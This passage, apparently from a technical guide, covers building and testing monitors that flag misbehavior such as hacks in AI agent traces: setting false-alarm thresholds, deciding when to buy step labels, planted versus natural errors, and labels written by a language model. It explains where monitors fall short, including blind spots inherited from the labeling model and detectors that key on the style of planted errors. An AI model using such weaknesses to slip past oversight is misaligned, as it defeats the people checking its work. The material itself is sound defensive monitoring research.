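Setting a threshold to limit alarms on clean traces requires many clean traces but no fine labels. With 100 clean traces, a 1 percent false-alarm rate corresponds to just one false alarm. Alfano and colleagues had 3,846 clean traces for this purpose, so 1 percent corresponded to about 38.

Someone should also read a random sample of the traces labeled clean, since a hack among them would push the threshold too high. If 100 such traces show no misbehavior, the rate of misbehavior among traces labeled clean could still be as high as about 3 percent.

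A threshold set on one group of traces may produce a different false-alarm rate on another. The Iris probe, set to flag at most 5 percent of clean validation traces, flagged 2.5 percent of clean traces from the researchers' simulated attacks, 6.9 percent of those from deployed systems and 0.6 percent of ordinary coding sessions. It flagged 19.3 percent of the clean traces supplied by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, although that sample was small. A developer should therefore set the threshold on traces from the system the detector will monitor.

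### When to buy chunk labels

Chunk labels are most likely to be worth buying when people agree on where the misbehavior is but the map doesn't find it. Suppose the two annotators agree on 70 percent of steps, picking the longest step is right in 20 percent of traces, and the map is right in 25 percent. The misbehavior's location is clear enough to label, and the current map hardly beats the longest-step baseline. If the map were already right in 65 percent of traces, new labels could improve its measured score very little.

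If a probe detects misbehavior well but locates it poorly, that is also a reason to buy finer labels. The version of the Iris probe trained on trace labels had this problem, and more trace labels would probably not have solved it.

In the short Who&When runs, SOAP's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive error 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for its top choice alone. The top three may be good enough for a reviewer who will read several steps anyway, but an automatic system that blocks single actions needs the top choice to be right.

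The source of the labeled traces can matter more than their number. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of their probe on 325,469 chunks from simulated attacks and another on 316,228 chunks that also included traces from deployed systems and vendors. On test traces from deployed systems and vendors, the mixed data raised average recall at low false-alarm rates from 43 to 69 percent. On simulated attacks, recall fell by about one percentage point.

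Planting errors in runs is a cheap way to get step labels, but planted errors may be a poor substitute for natural ones. Duan and colleagues' detector found 90.9 percent of planted errors but only 27.1 percent of the natural errors in TraceElephant, even though they trained it separately on each dataset. Planting can't explain the whole gap, because TraceElephant is also smaller, with 218 failed runs, and its runs are longer. But when they masked the content words in the runs with planted errors, accuracy was still 86.8 percent, so the detector may rely partly on the style or format of the planted steps.

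To decide how many labels to buy, a developer can train on a quarter, half and all of the labels it already has and plot the accuracy on the test traces. If accuracy is still rising, more labels will probably help. The Iris probe's accuracy was still rising at a million chunks. A simpler probe without a memory did about as well as Iris at 10,000 chunks but fell behind with more, so a developer with a small budget can start with the simpler design.

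### Labels written by a language model

Alfano and colleagues had good reason to use a language model to label a million chunks, since people could hardly have labeled that many. Making several calls per chunk would be too slow and expensive for live monitoring, but a probe can learn from the resulting labels and then run cheaply.

The main risk is that the detector learns the labeling model's mistakes and the test then counts them as correct. Suppose the labeling model misses one kind of hack that makes up 20 percent of all hacks. A detector trained on its labels finds 95 percent of the labeled hacks and none of the missed kind. Measured recall is 95 percent, but true recall is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 percent.

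Using the same source for training and test labels can also distort comparisons. The Iris probe flagged 93.1 percent of the harmful test chunks, while Kimi K3, a general language model prompted with the cyber policy, flagged 72.7 percent. The same labeling process produced the probe's training labels and the test labels, so part of the probe's lead may come from learning how the labeling model applies the policy.

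Imperfect labels can be good enough for choosing settings, as the rough image boxes were. Suppose a labeling model picks the right step in 80 of 100 traces, and two detectors have true accuracies of 60 and 50 percent. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated to the labeling model's, they will score about 48 and 40 percent against its labels, so the better detector still scores higher.

The order can change if one detector makes the same mistakes as the labeling model. Suppose the weaker detector is right on 45 of the 80 correctly labeled traces and 5 of the other 20, and it repeats the labeling model's mistake on the remaining 15. Its true accuracy is still 50 percent, but it now scores 45 + 15 = 60 percent against the model's labels and looks better than the detector that scores 48 percent. This is most likely when one detector learned from the labeling model and the other did not.

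A developer can catch both problems by running the labeling model on the 100 traces marked by people and scoring it the same way as the detector. If it agrees with the first annotator about as often as the second annotator does, and no kind of misbehavior stands out among its misses, its labels are probably good enough for training. The developer should still measure final accuracy against the human marks.
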